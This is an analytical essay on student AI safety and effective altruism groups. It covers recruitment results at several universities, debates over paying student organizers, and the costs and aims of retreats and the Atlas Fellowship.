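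The organizers advertised through the mailing lists of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked well-connected students to message their friends. They presented alignment as an interesting technical problem that was also extremely important, and talked less about doing good. They thought this pitch worked well and that other groups should copy it. They did not test it against another pitch, but the 230 applications show there was demand at these two universities before ChatGPT came out.

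One organizer told a reader that the technical pitch seemed to have drawn many people into the research programme who were excited about AI but cared little about safety. They might learn machine learning from the group and then work on making AI systems more powerful. The organizer advised beginning with several weeks on safety, so that anyone uninterested would leave before the technical material. Yet the update lists this ordering among the groups' mistakes. Many participants liked the recent research on the inner workings of neural networks best, but it came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many others had dropped out.

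The teaching was unusually good for a student club. All but one facilitator had done research on their group's topic, and most were PhD students. Participants did the reading during meetings, over dinner, so the organizers expanded the program from seven 90-minute sessions to ten two-hour sessions. If the first groups to meet in a week got little out of a reading, the organizers tried to replace it before the other groups met. They sometimes gave groups different readings to see which worked better, but did not publish the results.

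Harvard's team had an office near its members, where it held almost all its meetings. MIT's group moved between classrooms and lost far more of its participants. The organizers blamed the lack of an office, a later start, fewer friends joining together and a dislike of reading groups at MIT. Although the two groups taught the same course in the same city, they differed in too many ways for a useful comparison, and the organizers did not report attendance separately for each group.

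They were also unhappy with what they offered people who already knew the basics. Without planning to, they had given most of their attention to the introductory course. A research programme matched 20 students with mentors but started only in late October, and most of the students did little research. The two groups also held two retreats for a total of 85 people and planned a machine-learning bootcamp for January 2023.

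The update gives no budget, but it reports that more than a dozen organizers each gave over ten hours a week, and that several worked on the groups mostly full time. Over three months that is at least 1,500 hours, or 25 hours for each person still attending the introductory course, although some of this time went into the retreats and the office.

Neither the Harvard nor the MIT group seems to have published where its 2022 organizers and members work in 2026. CAIAC, another student group, listed Sam Marks of Anthropic as a speaker at a workshop the two groups held in April 2025. Marks organized the introductory fellowship in 2022, but his job isn't evidence of where the others work. He is also a poor example of someone the group recruited, because he was already running a course on the subject. A useful count would cover all 130 people who enrolled, including the 70 or so who left, as BlueDot's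 count did for its own 2022 course.

### British Columbia

Two final-year students, Lucy and Josh, decided in 2024 to start an AI safety group at the University of British Columbia, which had no visible AI safety community. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that they had hoped to get one to three students excited about the subject. In the first year, about 50 people took part in their programmes, more than 150 joined the group's online chat, and three social events drew 30 to 50 people each. They thought the popularity of chatbots and the university's size, over 60,000 students, had helped.

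Their main course had small groups, dinner and an hour of silent reading at each meeting. It received 58 applications in the first term and accepted 32. Attendance held up well, but careers changed less than the founders expected. Josh had believed that students thought so little about their careers that strong arguments about AI risk would redirect many of them. He asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The average was 3.41 among 22 people after the first session and 3.69 among 16 people after the last. The median was 3.5 both times.

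Even the small rise may only reflect who answered again. If the 16 people were among the original 22, and the six who did not answer again had averaged about 2.7 at the start, then the average for the 16 would not have changed.

Lucy and Josh knew of about seven former participants who were working in AI safety, and guessed that the group had contributed to some of those choices. They also described a man Lucy met at a dance class who came to their events and later got into MATS and a fellowship at Anthropic. He already knew about AI safety and had relevant research experience when she met him.

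Josh offered several explanations for the gap between interest and action. Jobs in the field are scarce and competitive, and UBC had no well-known alumni in them as examples. Few local faculty members worked on safety, and Western Canada had no major organisation in the field. Some students also had money worries or family expectations. He thought most members did not believe in the risk strongly enough to study unpaid while they applied for jobs. The founders had also defined AI safety broadly enough to include bias and deepfakes, so most members cared mainly about present-day harms and only a minority worried about extinction.

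Open Philanthropy funded the group, and most of the money went on food, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a meal. If nobody missed a session, the year's two introductory rounds and a programming course needed about 400 to 450 dinners, costing roughly C$4,000 to C$6,000. That is under C$900 for each of the seven people. The estimate leaves out social events and the unpaid labour of a team that grew to 12, and it assumes the group deserves credit for all seven.

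### Georgia Tech and Chicago

Georgia Tech's group grew out of the university's EA group, but about 30 of the 33 people in its first AI safety programme had no earlier contact with the EA group. It later became the AI Safety Initiative, and in 2024–25 it ran its introductory course in 16 groups of six to eight students, with support from Open Philanthropy. Its organizers estimated that fewer than 20% of the people who took the course became engaged members, although more than 90% of organizers and engaged members had taken it. By comparison, about half of the people who submitted work to the group's part of a hackathon later took the course or became active, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*.

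The following year was the best that any of these groups has reported. Khire, yix and colleagues (2026), in *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*, counted more than 15 members placed in AI safety roles and called the year an outlier. The roles include paid fellowships as well as full-time jobs. Some are at institutions such as the Georgia legislature, where the connection to AI safety depends on the specific work. The group received about 360 applications for its courses and accepted about 170 people. Half of the technical participants and 85% of the policy participants stayed to the end.

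Khire and colleagues attributed the placements to the time experienced organizers spent with a few promising people. They recommended more one-to-one conversations and had about four a week with newcomers. One of their success stories is Parv Mahajan, whom another organizer took to dinner and signed up as an organizer within a week. He later did a fellowship and became chief of staff at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Another is a researcher named Glenn, who went on to MATS after the organizers asked to hear about Glenn's work. Khire and colleagues also wrote that almost everyone in the group who won a competitive fellowship, or seemed likely to stay in the field, had shown interest early. Their method may therefore work mainly by finding people already close to the field and helping them enter it.

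The University of Chicago's group also came out of EA. *Salad Days* traces it to a 2022 dinner hosted by the university's EA group, after which a student asked around for people who were interested. It began cheaply, with baguettes and plain hummus for lunch every day. Chicago does not appear to have published a count of members or placements, so its results can't be compared with Georgia Tech's.

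Its organizers say that experienced members manage research projects for beginners, and an outside mentor gives a little time to each project. One organizer thought this could cut about a year from the three or more years it takes a student to get a job in the field. A Georgia Tech organizer doubted that the approach added much there, because under 5% of the new undergraduates who wanted to do research with the group had no earlier exposure to technical research.

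| | Harvard and MIT | British Columbia | Chicago | Georgia Tech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Autumn 2022 | 2024–25 | From 2022 | 2025–26 |
| People in courses | About 130 | About 50 | Unknown | About 170 |
| Stayed to the end | About 46% at last count | Most, by the founders' account | Unknown | 50% technical, 85% policy |
| Known careers | No count | About 7 people | No count | 15 or more, including fellowships |
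| Funding | Juan Gil and Worldline (spring 2022) | Open Philanthropy | Unknown | Open Philanthropy (2024–25) |
| Organizers' explanation | Technical pitch, expert facilitators, office | Scarce jobs, little local support, weak conviction | Experienced members manage beginners' research | Time spent on a few strong people |

Josh was disappointed with seven people and Georgia Tech's organizers were delighted with 15, but British Columbia's results were not obviously worse for the number of people it reached. Seven is about 14% of British Columbia's participants, while 15 is about 9% of the people Georgia Tech accepted that year. The comparison is crude, since some of Georgia Tech's 15 probably took the course in earlier years and some of its fellowships last only a few months.

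### Organizers, faculty and the next step

Having a few committed organizers seems to matter, partly because the organizers themselves go on to careers in the field. Lucy took up a full-time AI safety fellowship in London during the group's second term, and the founders described organizing as their way into the field. Mahajan was also an organizer. Rose and Zabel's 2020 survey showed the same pattern. If organizers make up a large share of a group's successes, a group with 12 organizers and 50 participants might be better value than one with three organizers and 200 participants.

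The case for local faculty is weaker than British Columbia's experience suggests. Georgia Tech's organizers spoke to about eight new professors in 2025–26. They obtained a free conference room, the dean's approval for a research centre, and verbal commitments from at least six faculty members to contribute to it. These gains are valuable to the university, but nearly all the placements the organizers listed were outside it, at places like METR and MATS. Khire and colleagues still complained of a lack of faculty working on AI safety. Harvard and MIT relied on PhD students, who could teach well and had fewer demands on their time than professors.

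Every group with published results struggled to offer a next step after the introductory course. British Columbia tried two short research projects, but nobody completed anything in the first and two people turned up to the second. Georgia Tech organised six research teams and expected publishable work from two. It also encouraged people to develop their own ideas and contact mentors, but none pursued a project on their own afterwards.

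Programming courses did little better. Several groups used materials from ARENA, a programme that teaches engineering skills for alignment research. At Georgia Tech, eight people had joined by the end of the first spring, and most planned to become full-time safety researchers. A year later, about 40 people had taken part but only two still worked with the group, and it stopped running the course. The University of British Columbia group kept nearly all of its 15 participants, but they got only halfway through the first chapter in seven weeks.

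Students therefore usually took the next step elsewhere, in competitive programmes with their own mentors and funding. A student group looks cheap because another organisation pays for the expensive part of the training. Some of those programmes reject most applicants, so a Georgia Tech student may have taken a place that would otherwise have gone to a student from another university.

### What the organizers of 13 groups agreed on

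Organizers from 13 groups have pooled their experience. Seven groups wrote accounts of their work, and about 15 organizers then met at a workshop and voted on 21 claims. They agreed, both times by 9 to 2, that participants should do the reading during sessions and that a group should accept fewer than half of applicants to its introductory course. Nobody opposed frequent social events. They thought mailing lists were the best way to advertise, that most large groups did too little to reach professors, and that it was difficult to attract graduate students or hand a group on to new leaders. They preferred a few good programmes to many poorly staffed ones.

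The advice to read during sessions has the best support. Harvard and British Columbia both used silent reading in sessions. Georgia Tech set reading in advance, found that many people did not do it, and considered changing back. But the advice concerns attendance and the quality of discussion, and British Columbia had good attendance but little change in career plans.

Other advice conflicts with individual groups' experience. The organizers favoured selective admission, but Georgia Tech missed several strong applicants when it had too few places and concluded that selection was unreliable enough to justify running more courses. In response to people leaving technical courses, Harvard and MIT wanted to reach the technical material sooner, while Georgia Tech decided to cut technical papers and spend more time on why AI safety matters. None of the three has published evidence that its solution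 worked.

Organizers also disagreed about research projects, programming courses and whether to keep a distance from EA groups. They called their conclusions rough early guesses, which is fair. Only people who had stayed in organizing and could attend a workshop voted, and they voted on what they believed had worked, without data on what participants did afterward.

Groups that write publicly about their work are probably better run than average and at better-placed universities. Harvard and MIT can draw on some of the world's strongest technical students. British Columbia's founders wrote after turnout had far exceeded their goals, and Georgia Tech's organizers wrote after their best year. Failed groups tend to leave fewer records. *Help (Re)start AI Safety at UPenn*, an appeal to revive a lapsed group at the University of Pennsylvania, says the organizers were still regaining access to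 the group's email and other accounts.

Even published accounts can become outdated. Oxford students who started a group in January 2022 wrote *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* that year, but later added that they no longer endorsed everything in it and had made the full document private. An organizer there has since written *Mistakes I Made Running an AI Safety Student Group*, partly about how hard it is to delegate dull work to fellow students who didn't join to be managed. Organizers usually write at the end of a term or a year, when they know how many people came but not what those people will go on to do.

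### Pressure on newcomers

Most criticism of student recruitment was about EA groups. In *Bad omens in current community building*, Hawking (2022) described organizers who read introductory talks from scripts and recorded details of conversations in a contact database without asking. One organizer admitted that if a series of moves could turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play them. Hawking thought these methods put off the people best at thinking for themselves.

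The argument depends on how groups measured success, which for CEA's paid organizers meant the number of highly engaged members. Hawking imagined two students at a first meeting. Alice, who has met many persuasive ideologies, disputes the assumptions, and the facilitators thank her without answering. Bob has no plans for his life and finds the arguments thrilling. An organizer who needs more engaged members will spend the evening with Bob. If many groups do the same, the movement gradually loses its critics, and nobody notices because people who leave rarely explain why.

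An organizer in Cambridge, England, supported this with an observation from a fair for new students. People at a nearby table overheard about ten groups of three discussing whether EA was a cult, out of 2,000 to 3,000 people who passed by. Another reader gave little weight to the remarks of a few 18-year-olds, and pointed out that one could as easily invent a sceptic who joins and a follower who goes elsewhere. This is a fair objection to the Alice and Bob example, but Hawking also drew on personal experience and the stories of four friends. Feedback from people who had left could have settled the question, but groups did not collect it, and Hawking suggested offering those people pizza in return for it.

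Hawking accepted that AI safety was a special case, in which one person working on the problem might be worth more than a hundred sympathetic researchers who would not change careers. But Hawking also believed that the best safety researchers reason unusually well. If so, a group that drives away sceptics could grow and still lose most of its value.

Dave, who had just resigned as president of Columbia University's EA group, made a more personal complaint in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023). Three months after joining, he attended a conference and a retreat in San Francisco and went home believing that AI safety was the most important problem. He later decided he had adopted the view because the people around him held it. People who agreed got approval, while people who disagreed had to justify themselves. As president, he asked the five members of an introductory fellowship which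 problem they thought most pressing. Two said AI safety, though neither had a background in AI. Dave encouraged those two to apply for conferences and advanced courses, and did not follow up with the other three.

One reader thought two out of five was weak evidence of groupthink, and another pointed out that nobody expects people to study climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. Dave suspected that he had overestimated facilitators' influence, and that people who became highly engaged had mostly held similar views already. British Columbia's survey and Georgia Tech's experience support his suspicion. If courses mainly identify people already inclined to agree, they harm students' judgement less than the critics feared and create fewer new researchers than funders hoped.

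The leader of CEA's university groups team replied that the problem was real and that CEA was already screening for it. CEA most often refused to support a group because its organizers agreed with the ideas without understanding the main arguments for and against them. It told those organizers to read more and apply again. Dave had also argued that paying organizers damaged a group's image, and the team was considering whether to stop offering stipends.

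Other critics thought that organizers should recruit less. *Community Builders Spend Too Much Time Community Building* argued that they should spend more time on their own learning. One reader broadly agreed, but thought that learning together required at least three seriously committed people, so a new group might have to over-recruit at first. Harvard's team found its committed members before it opened a large introductory course, but it could do so only because others had spent a term on outreach. Its organizers later regretted how much the course had displaced work for existing members.

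One reply to Dave, which the CEA team leader found compelling, proposed that AI safety should have its own movement, separate from EA. EA groups could then ask which problems matter most without steering everyone to one answer. A separate AI safety group that is open about its aims also avoids the complaint that a course on doing good turns out to be a course on AI. The 13 groups' organizers voted almost unanimously to mention catastrophic risks in their advertising. Another reader worried that separation would leave each side with fewer people to disagree with. Students who join an AI safety group are less likely to meet anyone there who thinks malaria or factory farming matters more.

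## Paying student organizers

Dave's worry that paying organizers damaged a group's image applied to AI safety groups as well as EA groups, because Open Philanthropy's University Organizer Fellowship paid organizers of both from mid-2022. Unlike the introductory fellowships, it paid people to run groups and included no course.

Applicants estimated how many hours a week they would spend on the group, and the funder paid a lump sum based on that estimate. They could also ask for money for food, rooms and retreats. Open Philanthropy did not treat the recipients as employees, and most worked 15 hours a week or less. By August 2022 Bergal and Zabel had assessed 78 organizers directly and offered money to 47 of them, or 60%. Bergal cared most about open-mindedness and a sound grasp of the group's subject. She thought an energetic organizer who misunderstood the arguments could do more harm than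 a less ambitious one, because more people would hear the mistakes.

Open Philanthropy spread the programme's $6.8 million for 2022 to 2024 over around 135 listed places, a few of them duplicates, from Stanford to Lupane State University in Zimbabwe. The average is a little over $50,000 per place. Open Philanthropy had already recorded $5.9 million by April 2024, so the pace may have slowed well before the funder changed its policy, although the record could lag behind the grants. The total also excludes some similar spending, such as a separate $250,000 Open Philanthropy grant to Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who travelled between EA groups at several American universities and used part of the money to pay their organizers.

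The EA groups came first, but Zabel wanted to try other kinds. She suspected that funders overrated the route through EA philosophy because they had taken it themselves. She argued that most people already think human extinction would be terrible, so a student who believes AI might cause it doesn't need EA philosophy to want to help. She also expected paying organizers to seem more natural in an AI safety group than in an EA group, because technology jobs pay well and an AI safety group doesn't claim that its budget is the best possible use of money.

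### What an hour was worth

The programme's early page quoted full-time salaries, which Open Philanthropy prorated for part-time work. It offered American undergraduates the equivalent of $45,000 to $80,000 a year. Dividing by 2,000 working hours gives the hourly rates in the first column below. The second column shows the rates on the page by December 2024.

| | Early rate per hour | Later rate per hour |
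|---|---|---|
| US undergraduates | $22.50 to $40 | $21 to $27 |
| Other US organizers | $30 to $47.50 | $25 to $32 |
| UK undergraduates | £15.90 to £23.90 | £15 to £19 |
| Other UK organizers | £17.90 to £27.95 | £18 to £23 |

The top rate for American undergraduates fell by about a third, while the bottom barely moved.

Zabel defended generous pay by pointing to how much the groups in her survey with Rose differed, even among the top universities. She was fairly confident that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be worth it if it made the group five percentage points more likely to be very strong rather than median. She thought a median group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one.

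That raise costs $4,500 for an organizer who works ten hours a week over a 30-week academic year. If it makes a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong, the funder spends $90,000 for each additional very strong group, or $270,000 if the group has three such organizers. If a very strong group has ten strong members and a median one has four, each additional strong member costs $15,000 with one organizer and $45,000 with three. Zabel did not publish the value she put on a strong member because the estimates contained sensitive judgments about people's work, so outsiders can't check whether this was a good price. The five points were also an assumption, and she described the higher pay as an experiment worth trying for a few years.

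She saw that good pay might attract people who did not share the funder's goals, and that an organizer's output is hard to measure from a distance. But she had heard many stories of low pay putting off promising people. She also knew that outsiders might think the spending frivolous. Her general policy was to explain an unusual decision rather than drop it for fear of disapproval.

### The argument about free spending

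People were already debating that disapproval. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, reported that he now spent more time answering objections to how EA used its money than to its ideas. People asked why a charity-minded movement was paying for his transatlantic flights, or sending privileged students to a rented house for the weekend. Some were committed members, and one was a sympathetic student who might otherwise have been more involved. Their objections mattered more than those of critics who would never have joined, because these were the people the movement wanted to recruit.

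Rosenfeld also worried about how money affects students' judgment. He described a first-year student who reads a free book and finds that, if he starts a longtermist group, EA organisations will pay for his time, fly him to conferences and cover his expenses. No other student society can match the offer. Rosenfeld doubted that such a student would look hard for flaws in longtermism, and he had met several organizers who were unconvinced by it but took part for the money. This is a stronger objection to stipends than the complaint about appearances, because explaining the spending better would not fix it.

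He still thought most of the spending was justified, but suggested that groups publish rough cost-benefit estimates for retreats and socials, book cheaper hotels and flights, and remember that every $5,000 spent on a speculative project could have saved a life elsewhere.

Several readers had seen the opposite reaction. One had doubted EA's sincerity early on because the community hesitated to spend on things that seemed clearly worth the money. Ben West found that job candidates were more likely to ask why an important organisation did not pay more than to ask why it paid so much. Another reader pointed out that a frugal movement recruits frugal people and then overestimates how many others feel the same. All of this evidence was anecdotal, including Rosenfeld's, and people whom the spending had driven away were unlikely to be reading an EA forum.

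MacAskill answered the wider complaint a month later. He accepted that students who care about morality often dislike extravagance, and he thought this was rational. Living on rice and beans is a sign of sincerity because it is easier for a sincere person than for someone who is pretending, whereas either might fly business class. But few people want to live on rice and beans forever, and the early movement had turned away many capable people who didn't. He thought most of the damage came from mistakes such as joking about money or choosing luxurious surroundings, which groups could avoid without cutting useful spending.

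He also praised Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, for driving a Corolla. FTX failed six months later, and the car had been a poor guide to how Bankman-Fried ran the company. Signs of frugality like this are easy to fake, which weakens the case for managing appearances at all. Giving up a paid job to run a student group is a signal that is harder to fake, and paying organizers a stipend weakens that signal.

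MacAskill warned people with ambitious plans that getting money was still difficult, citing an FTX Future Fund call that rejected over 95% of applications. Open Philanthropy, however, funded 60% of the organizers it assessed, so a student could reasonably conclude that money for running a group was easy to get.

### What the organizers reported

Open Philanthropy later asked the organizers it funded what effect the money had, and Rose summarised their answers in December 2024. On average, organizers reported that stipends increased their motivation, the hours they worked and how effective they thought they were. For some, the stipend determined whether they organized at all. Rose described the overall effect as "substantive" but "not enormous".

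The same organizers said that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, so some organizers avoided mentioning them. Organizers' own attitudes were mixed.

Rose did not report the number of respondents, the response rate or the number of extra hours, and Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published the data since. The reported benefits are probably overstated, because they come from people who had received the money and might want more. Their reports of disapproval are more credible, since admitting it did not help their case. But nobody appears to have asked the students who disapproved, so the surveys don't show whether those students stayed or left.

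### The end of undergraduate stipends

Open Philanthropy stopped accepting new applications for undergraduate stipends from all groups on 1 January 2025, when it handed the EA groups to CEA. Organizers who already had grants kept them, in most cases until the end of the academic year. Rose called the change a difficult decision with no obvious answer and said other funders might reasonably disagree.

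He gave two reasons besides the surveys. Groups in other fields seldom pay undergraduates for part-time organizing. Listeners also have limited patience for students who want to discuss unusual ideas, and he preferred that the students not use it up defending their own pay. Rose cited the post by Rosenfeld, who had by then become his colleague, and acknowledged that free spending had been much more common when Rosenfeld wrote it.

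Open Philanthropy cut organizers' pay but kept funding food, retreats and sometimes offices, the kinds of spending Rosenfeld's critics had mostly complained about in 2022. Rose answered that these expenses gave better value for their cost, even when they were unusual. Open Philanthropy now described typical expense requests as $2,000 to $10,000 a year, whereas earlier pages had given a range of up to $40,000.

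In January 2025 Rose corrected the announcement to let graduate students in groups outside EA keep their stipends. He wrote that paying them is less unusual and that their time is worth more on average. The exception matters to AI safety groups because PhD students did most of the teaching at Harvard and MIT.

The reasons given in 2024 fit EA groups better than AI safety groups. Zabel had predicted in 2022 that AI safety groups would have less trouble explaining pay, which was one of her reasons for funding them. Rose did not report the survey answers separately for the two kinds of group, so it is unclear whether that prediction failed or a single rule for both was easier to run.

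### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that Open Philanthropy was choosing less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal. A funder that does this has to spend more elsewhere to achieve the same good. He also thought the change made organizers' explanations worse. They used to be able to say that their pay was cost-effective. Now they would have to add that the funder had dropped it because people found it strange, in a club meant to teach people to accept strange conclusions when the argument is good. He expected the compromise to lose more respect than the stipends had.

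Zach Stein-Perlman called the argument circular. He argued that Open Philanthropy would be compromising its principles only if it believed the change did less good, and that it believed the opposite after counting the effect on recruits. Habryka answered that this reasoning could excuse almost anything, including misrepresenting one's principles to attract more people.

Stein-Perlman is right that if a stipend drives away some of the students it is supposed to help recruit, that loss should count against the stipend. Habryka's worry about honesty has less force here, because Rose published his reasons, including the evidence in favour of stipends. Habryka's point about explanation is harder to dismiss, since students who disliked the stipends might have changed their minds after hearing the case for them. The surveys do not show how often organizers tried to make that case.

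Another commenter, David T, questioned the premise that stipends were good value. Paid organizers can do more than volunteers and still not do enough to justify the money. Habryka conceded that he was inferring Open Philanthropy's view from past conversations with its staff, who had rated university groups well above most other grants. But a group can be an excellent investment even if paying its organizers adds little.

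One reader advised others to see the exchange as part of a longer conflict, since Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, appeared to have stopped funding Lightcone. That may explain the tone of Habryka's comments, but it is irrelevant to whether the stipends were worth their cost.

### How much goodwill a stipend can lose

In an invented example, a student organizer earns $24 an hour, the middle of the later American range, for ten hours a week over 30 weeks, or $7,200 in total. The same student would volunteer eight hours a week without pay, so the stipend raises the hours by a quarter. Suppose the group gains active members in proportion to those hours, 20 a year without the stipend and 25 with it. If nobody minds the stipend, the five extra members cost $1,440 each.

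Now suppose that the stipend puts off some of those 25. If its cost did not matter, the stipend would break even when the group fell back to 20, a loss of 20%. But a funder that values each new member at $2,000 needs 3.6 members beyond those 20 to recover the $7,200 cost. The group must then keep at least 23.6 of the 25, so a loss of about 6% is enough to make the stipend a bad purchase.

The surveys found that some organizers would have done no organizing without pay. If this is true of one in ten, and nobody else would have run their groups, the average group would have 18 members without stipends instead of 20, so stipends could cause a larger loss and still be worthwhile.

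| Value of a new member | Break-even loss if every organizer would volunteer | Break-even loss if one in ten would not |
|---|---|---|
| $1,440 | 0% | 8% |
| $2,000 | 6% | 14% |
| $5,000 | 14% | 22% |
| Money no object | 20% | 28% |

"Mildly to moderately negative" is too vague to show whether the loss is above or below most of these figures. The result depends just as much on the gain in hours. If the extra two hours a week are only half as productive as the first eight, the stipend adds 2.5 members at $2,880 each, which is too expensive if a member is worth $2,000, even when nobody objects to the stipend. The same $7,200 would have paid for about 13 places on BlueDot's 2022 course at £440 each, although a year in a campus group gives a student much more contact than eight weeks online.

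The example treats all members as equal, which probably favours the stipend. Rosenfeld and MacAskill both thought that spending especially put off morally serious students. If they are right, a group that loses 6% of its members may lose much more than 6% of the good its members would have done.

### Students who need the money

The example also leaves out the effect on who becomes an organizer. When the Centre for Effective Altruism explained the change to its groups, one organizer replied that a grant from Open Philanthropy had done the most to let her start her group. She had no unusual financial difficulty, but without the grant she would have needed a job, and she did not think she could combine one with her studies and running a group alone. She feared that organizing would become limited to students with money.

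Another commenter collected press figures on how common her position was. About 56% of full-time British undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week, and 43% of full-time American students worked for pay. Many students also serve on committees unpaid, but usually for two to five hours a week and alongside several others. A volunteer group can divide its work among more people in the same way, but it then loses the few heavily committed organizers whom groups such as Georgia Tech's credited with their results.

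Other readers guessed that most applicants wanted a reward for their time and would have organized anyway. CEA's university groups lead accepted that some people depended on stipends and said the important question was how many. Rose's summary does not include that number.

The number matters beyond the size of the groups because organizing often leads to a career in the field, as it did for Lucy at British Columbia and Mahajan at Georgia Tech. If only students who can work for free get that start, better-off candidates gain an advantage in a competitive job market, and the field loses some people who would have been good at the work.

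Jason, a commenter on Rose's post, proposed keeping stipends for undergraduates in financial need and capping them at normal campus wages. David T also suggested means-tested or lower stipends. Universities already assess need for financial aid, so a funder could use their test. In the invented example, paying only the organizers who would otherwise do nothing adds 25 members for $7,200, or $288 each. That is a fifth of the cost per member gained by paying someone who would have volunteered. Campus-level wages would lower the cost further and might also draw less criticism. The main difficulty is that financial need differs from dependence on the stipend, and applicants have a reason to exaggerate both.

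No large funder seems to have tried it. The Centre for Effective Altruism said in December 2024 that it was exploring pay for part-time organizers and hoped to publish more by summer 2025, but its *Group Support Grants* still exclude payment for anyone's time. Kairos, which took over funding for the AI safety groups, has kept the limit on stipends. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) lists stipends as a benefit for graduate students only.

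## Retreats and residential programmes for students

When Open Philanthropy ended undergraduate stipends, it kept paying for retreats like the two that the Harvard and MIT groups held. Residential programmes are longer than retreats, lasting a week or more. One of the most expensive was for high school students.

### How a retreat is supposed to work

*We ran the first West Coast EA retreat* describes a weekend at Bass Lake, California, with 50 university students and 13 guests. Its organizers thought a retreat could motivate people who already knew a little about EA to look further into it, introduce them to professionals they would not otherwise meet, and give them friends in the movement.

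A three-day retreat also gives students perhaps 30 hours of talks, meals and conversation, compared with about 25 hours of reading and discussion in BlueDot's eight-week course in 2022. Bass Lake had one professional guest for every four students, so a student could raise the same doubt with several of them over a weekend.

*University Groups Should Do More Retreats* made the strongest claim for this format, describing repeated encounters with people who had accepted EA's arguments but carried on as before until they went on a retreat. One organizer guessed, without much confidence, that the typical attendee becomes slightly more interested, while 5% to 10% change their priorities substantially. If so, most of a retreat's value comes from one or two people in every 20, and an average satisfaction score is a poor measure of the effect on them.

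### What the Atlas Fellowship cost

In April 2022 Jonas Vollmer, Ashley Lin and Sydney von Arx announced the Atlas Fellowship in *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022). The fellowship offered about 100 high school students from around the world a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme. Fellows could spend the scholarship on tuition, tutoring, research or travel to conferences.

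The FTX Future Fund and Open Philanthropy each committed $5 million to the Atlas Fellowship that spring. Open Philanthropy's share went through CEA, according to Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Open Philanthropy's *Atlas Fellowship* grant list also includes $1.8 million for general support, granted in December 2022, a month after FTX failed, and $2 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy gave $8.8 million in all, and the two funders together committed $13.8 million.

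Most of the FTX money probably arrived. Lucido Data's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, a summary of the charity's tax filings, lists revenue of about $14 million for 2022 to 2024. However, Cause IQ, another summary, lists $6.6 million for 2022, while Lucido Data lists $8.5 million.

Lucido Data puts Atlas's 2022 expenses at $8.1 million. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, also drawn from the filings, attributes $2.9 million of this to the five 11-day summer programmes, which took 106 students in total, at about $27,000 per student before any scholarship. The other $5.2 million is close to the cost of 106 scholarships.

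| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 106 in the tax filing, 111 by the organizers' count | Up to 100 planned |
| Scholarship | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Total expenses | $8.1 million | $4.5 million |
| Expenses per fellow | $73,000 to $76,000 | At least $45,000 |

An Atlas place in 2022 cost more than 130 times as much as a place on BlueDot's course that year. Atlas's scholarship fell by $40,000 in 2023, but its spending per fellow fell by only about $30,000. Staff and venues may have cost more per student in 2023, although total spending that year probably also includes work unrelated to that summer's fellows.

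### Selection and aims

Atlas Fellowship (2023), the programme's website, described three stages of selection for the second year: a preliminary form, written answers that took two to five hours, and video interviews for the best applicants. One question was whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy human food or human music. Staff looked for intellectual ability, curiosity, initiative and a willingness to seek opposing evidence. They suggested olympiad medals, original research or an SAT score of at least 1500 as signs of ability.

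Atlas does not appear to have published its number of applicants, so its acceptance rate is unknown. Its first fellows came from 18 countries, but four of the roughly 100 places went to pupils at one English school, according to *Perse students chosen for groundbreaking US education project*. Students like these have many other opportunities, so it is hard to credit a summer programme with what they do later.

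Open Philanthropy paid for the Atlas Fellowship from its budget for growing the longtermist community, and wanted it to help talented students "pursue highly impactful careers". The organizers described its purpose differently. In the second year's *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, they wrote that they did not select students for shared values or design the programme to change career plans. They wanted to build a community of people who reason carefully and start ambitious projects, and expected good things to follow.

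These aims are compatible, since a student who learns to reason well may choose to work on AI safety without being prompted. But they imply different measures of success. If a fellow starts a good software company, the organizers can count that as a success, while a funder trying to reduce catastrophic risk has gained little.

### The argument over $50,000

Early in 2023, a rejected applicant with friends among the fellows posted *Atlas Fellowship: why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each?* The applicant estimated the full cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow, a little above what the tax filings imply. The post asked whether $25,000 would have attracted 80% to 90% of the same people. SPARC, a free summer programme that teaches similar material, drew talented students without a large scholarship. The applicant also reported that many fellows had parents who could pay for university.

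One fellow replied with results from a poll Vollmer had run. Of 50 to 60 respondents, seven said their parents were paying for everything and nine already had a full scholarship, while 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. The critic objected that anyone hoping for more money had a reason to say yes. Even so, the poll suggests that the critic's friends were not typical.

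Another fellow said the money was valuable because it did not have to be spent on tuition. Ordinary scholarships rarely let a teenager hire a tutor, fund a small project or take a gap year to work unpaid. But many fellows had not yet spent any of the money, so the main benefit was still to come. A third defence was that if a few fellows achieve far more than the rest, it makes sense to pay a lot to attract one of them. That argument needs evidence that the money changed who applied.

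Atlas cut its scholarship from $50,000 to $10,000 in its second year. If the quality of applicants held up, most of the original $50,000 was unnecessary. The organizers had scored applications from both years but do not appear to have published a comparison. They did not explain the cut when they announced the second round, though the collapse of FTX, one of their two funders, is an obvious possible reason.

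An organizer welcomed thoughtful criticism in principle but declined to answer the critic because the post had leaked private documents and made accusations against a student. That was a fair reason not to join the thread, but it did not prevent Atlas from publishing the figures elsewhere.

### What happened to the fellows

The organizers reported that the 2022 fellows rated the programme 9 out of 10, both immediately afterwards and several months later. More than 80% answered the anonymous surveys. The median fellow reported using techniques, such as adjusting their degree of confidence, about once a week, up from about once a month before the programme. One organizer judged the programme "fairly transformative" for roughly 30% of fellows.

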